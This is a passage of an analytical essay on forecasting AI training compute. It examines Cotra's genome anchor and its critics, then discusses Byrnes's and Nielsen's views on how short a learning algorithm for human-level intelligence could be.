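In the same 2020 report, Cotra used the size of the genome to forecast when AI would transform the economy, raising its growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She tried to estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a model, and used several facts about biology as starting points, or anchors. Her general formula was

training operations = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

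Here *F* is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, *P* is its number of weights, and *K* and α are constants that determine how many examples a model with *P* weights needs. *H* is the length of an example, meaning how many seconds of experience pass before training produces a signal of whether the model did well.

For the genome anchor, she set the values this way:

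- *F* was 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the human brain.
- *P* was 750 million, one weight for each byte of the uncompressed genome. She allowed for an error of about a thousandfold in either direction.
- *H* averaged about five years, because natural selection acts on whether an animal survives and reproduces, which takes years to find out.

With one example for each weight, these values give about 1.2 × 10³³ operations. Cotra's median, with her own estimates of *K* and α, was 3 × 10³³. For a network of the usual kind, she estimated about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights and, with similarly long examples, a median of 10³⁸ operations. The genome anchor thus reduced the operations needed for training by a factor of about 30,000. Cotra considered it because evolution had searched among small genomes that build large brains, which is easier than searching among all possible large brains, and researchers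 might manage something similar.

Cotra herself was sceptical. A model with so few weights would have to use each one in millions of operations at every step, while ordinary networks use each weight in about 1 to 100. Designing such a model would take much more knowledge of how brains develop, and if it were easy, researchers would already have done it to save money. Nobody knew whether the usual training methods would work on it.

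She also calculated what the anchor implied for a mouse, whose genome is about as large as a human's. Training a model with a tenth of a mouse brain's computing power to learn new video games as well as a person does would cost about $2 million, compared with $200 million for an ordinary network. She took the absence of such models as substantial evidence against the anchor. She found it more plausible that the genome limits only how many of the training examples have to be years long, which is a weaker version of the anchor.

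*Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI* says the anchor "makes no sense to me". The main objection is that the anchor matches the genome with the wrong part of an AI system. A trained model's weights already contain what it learned, so they are more like an adult's synapses. The genome would correspond to the network's design and training settings, which take far fewer than 750 million numbers to specify.

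One can defend the anchor by treating the weights as the genome and the model's temporary memory while it runs as the synapses. The memory would then have to hold at least 100,000 times as many numbers as there are weights. Cotra had no working example of such a model, and the large models since 2020 have had more weights than hers, with even the smaller Olmo 3 model having nine times as many.

The anchor also had little effect on the forecast. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* notes that Cotra put 90% of her probability on the anchors combined, and by her own account she relied most on those based on ordinary networks. Her central date for transformative AI fell in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, argues that this date was about twenty years too late, mainly because she underestimated how fast training methods would improve. She expected their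 efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but later data put the growth at about 200%. Dropping every anchor except the one for an ordinary network with examples of medium length barely changes the result.

The genome anchor is hard to test by waiting to see when transformative AI arrives. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train. According to the figures in the review, growing computing power and better methods together multiply what training can achieve by 10.7 a year. At that rate, AI companies would reach the genome anchor's 3 × 10³³ in about 2030, and the 3 × 10³⁴ required for an ordinary network with medium-length examples only a year later. If transformative AI arrives around then, we couldn't tell from the date which anchor was right.

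### What the text supplies

The biggest problem with using language models as evidence for Kurzweil is that they learn mostly from human writing, which is itself a product of human brains. A model can learn to imitate each step of a proof that a mathematician had to discover. The training code therefore doesn't have to contain whatever enables people to invent mathematics. Children also learn from other people, but the human species developed language and mathematics without being taught them. A better test of Kurzweil's claim would be a short program that learned to think from what a child sees and hears, and nobody has yet built one that comes close to an adult's range of abilities.

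Some of the engineering is also in the data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a set of 100 billion tokens that the developers chose to improve particular abilities after pretraining. A tenth of it is educational computer code, and at least 8% is synthetic mathematics, which other AI models helped to write. Synthetic text can carry information from the weights of the model that wrote it. The developers also removed passages that overlapped with the tests they planned to use. These choices add little to the length of the training code, but without them the model would be different and probably worse.

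These models also didn't come from reverse-engineering the brain, the route Kurzweil favoured. Artificial neural networks began as a simplified picture of real neurons, but the transformer, the type of network in Olmo 3 and nanochat, came out of work on machine translation in 2017. Nobody has shown that the brain adjusts its synapses the way these programs adjust their weights. Allen and Greaves listed three routes in 2011, and language models followed the one they described as building something equivalent from scratch. Language models may help show how much specification intelligence needs, but they offer little support for Kurzweil's forecast about understanding the brain.

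### Byrnes's case for a simpler algorithm

Steven Byrnes thinks a better learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, has yet to be found. In 2025 he wrote that it would probably be found within 25 years, though he wasn't overwhelmingly confident. He treats the genome's size as evidence for a simple algorithm, but he relies more on what people can learn.

Byrnes uses the example of rocket engineering. People can learn it, yet our ancestors had no rockets or anything like them, so natural selection can't have given the brain a special mechanism for it. Rocket engineering resembles toolmaking or tracking animals only in very general ways: patterns recur, things consist of other things, and what happens in one place usually depends on what is nearby. He argues that a learning algorithm based only on such general assumptions can't be very intricate.

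He finds further support in the cortex, where different regions have similar circuits and seem to learn their functions from experience. The rewired ferrets are one reason to believe this. According to Nielsen's appendix to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, the researchers trained the animals to respond differently to lights from different directions, so they could apparently see a little with the auditory cortex. But the tests covered only crude vision, and Nielsen considers this limited evidence that different parts of the brain learn in the same way.

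Byrnes accepts that parts of the brain are complicated. Something in it specifies exactly which muscles to contract to vomit, for example. He expects people to build superintelligent AI before they understand every such detail, and an AI developer can leave these details out. If he is right, the part of the innate design that AI needs is much smaller than the genome bound.

The rocket argument rules out a built-in mechanism for rockets, but the brain could still have many built-in mechanisms for other things. An engineer might combine separate abilities for judging shapes, handling tools, using language and guessing causes, each with its own evolutionary history. Marvin Minsky, Kurzweil's old mentor, argued along these lines that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, and that intelligence comes from their diversity. Nielsen mentions other evidence for specialised mechanisms,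 such as the many behaviours found in every human culture, including music, dance and pronouns. He isn't persuaded, because different regions may still follow common principles, much as comets and planets obey the same law of gravity.

Language models provide another reason for doubt. Their training code makes few assumptions about any subject, as Byrnes expects of a simple learning algorithm, yet they need thousands of lifetimes' worth of text. The brain may need less data because it uses one compact idea that nobody has found, or because evolution gave it a long list of useful expectations. Cotra suggests that babies may have expectations about faces, the structure of language, the edges of objects and how things move. The rocket argument doesn't show which explanation is right, and only the compact idea would make the missing algorithm short.

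Another possibility is that AI doesn't need a new algorithm. Astral Codex Ten notes that by 2026 no new paradigm had replaced the one Cotra studied and that progress had mostly followed the established trends. If larger versions of current systems can learn everything people can, Byrnes is right that a fairly simple learning algorithm is enough but wrong that researchers still have to discover it. His best answer is that people invented rocket engineering, while language models learned it from what people wrote. That difference is real, but it will matter less if the models start to develop whole new fields on their own.

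### A thousand lines

Nielsen didn't believe that anyone would ever find a program of up to a thousand lines that could think at least as well as a human. He also doubted that an easily described neural network could do it. But he thought researchers should act as though such a program existed, because optimists try more things and so discover more, even when they turn out to be wrong.

Karpathy's 200 lines cast some doubt on Nielsen's limit, though they don't refute him, since a program that invents names is nowhere near human thought. If the rest really is efficiency, then a program of well under a thousand lines, with enough time and all of Olmo's pretraining data, could train a network about as good as Olmo was after pretraining. The later stages would need more code, but perhaps not much more. The network is also fairly easy to describe before training, since it repeats one kind of layer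 many times, but a description of the trained network has to include billions of weights.

The answer therefore depends on whether the data counts as part of the program. If it does, Olmo's program is 24.5 trillion bytes long, and Nielsen's doubt holds for every language model built so far. Leaving the data out is the fairer comparison with a genome, and in that case no known law prevents a thousand lines from being enough. Such a program could still be very hard to find. Karpathy needed about ten years and several earlier projects to simplify his, and he started from working language models.
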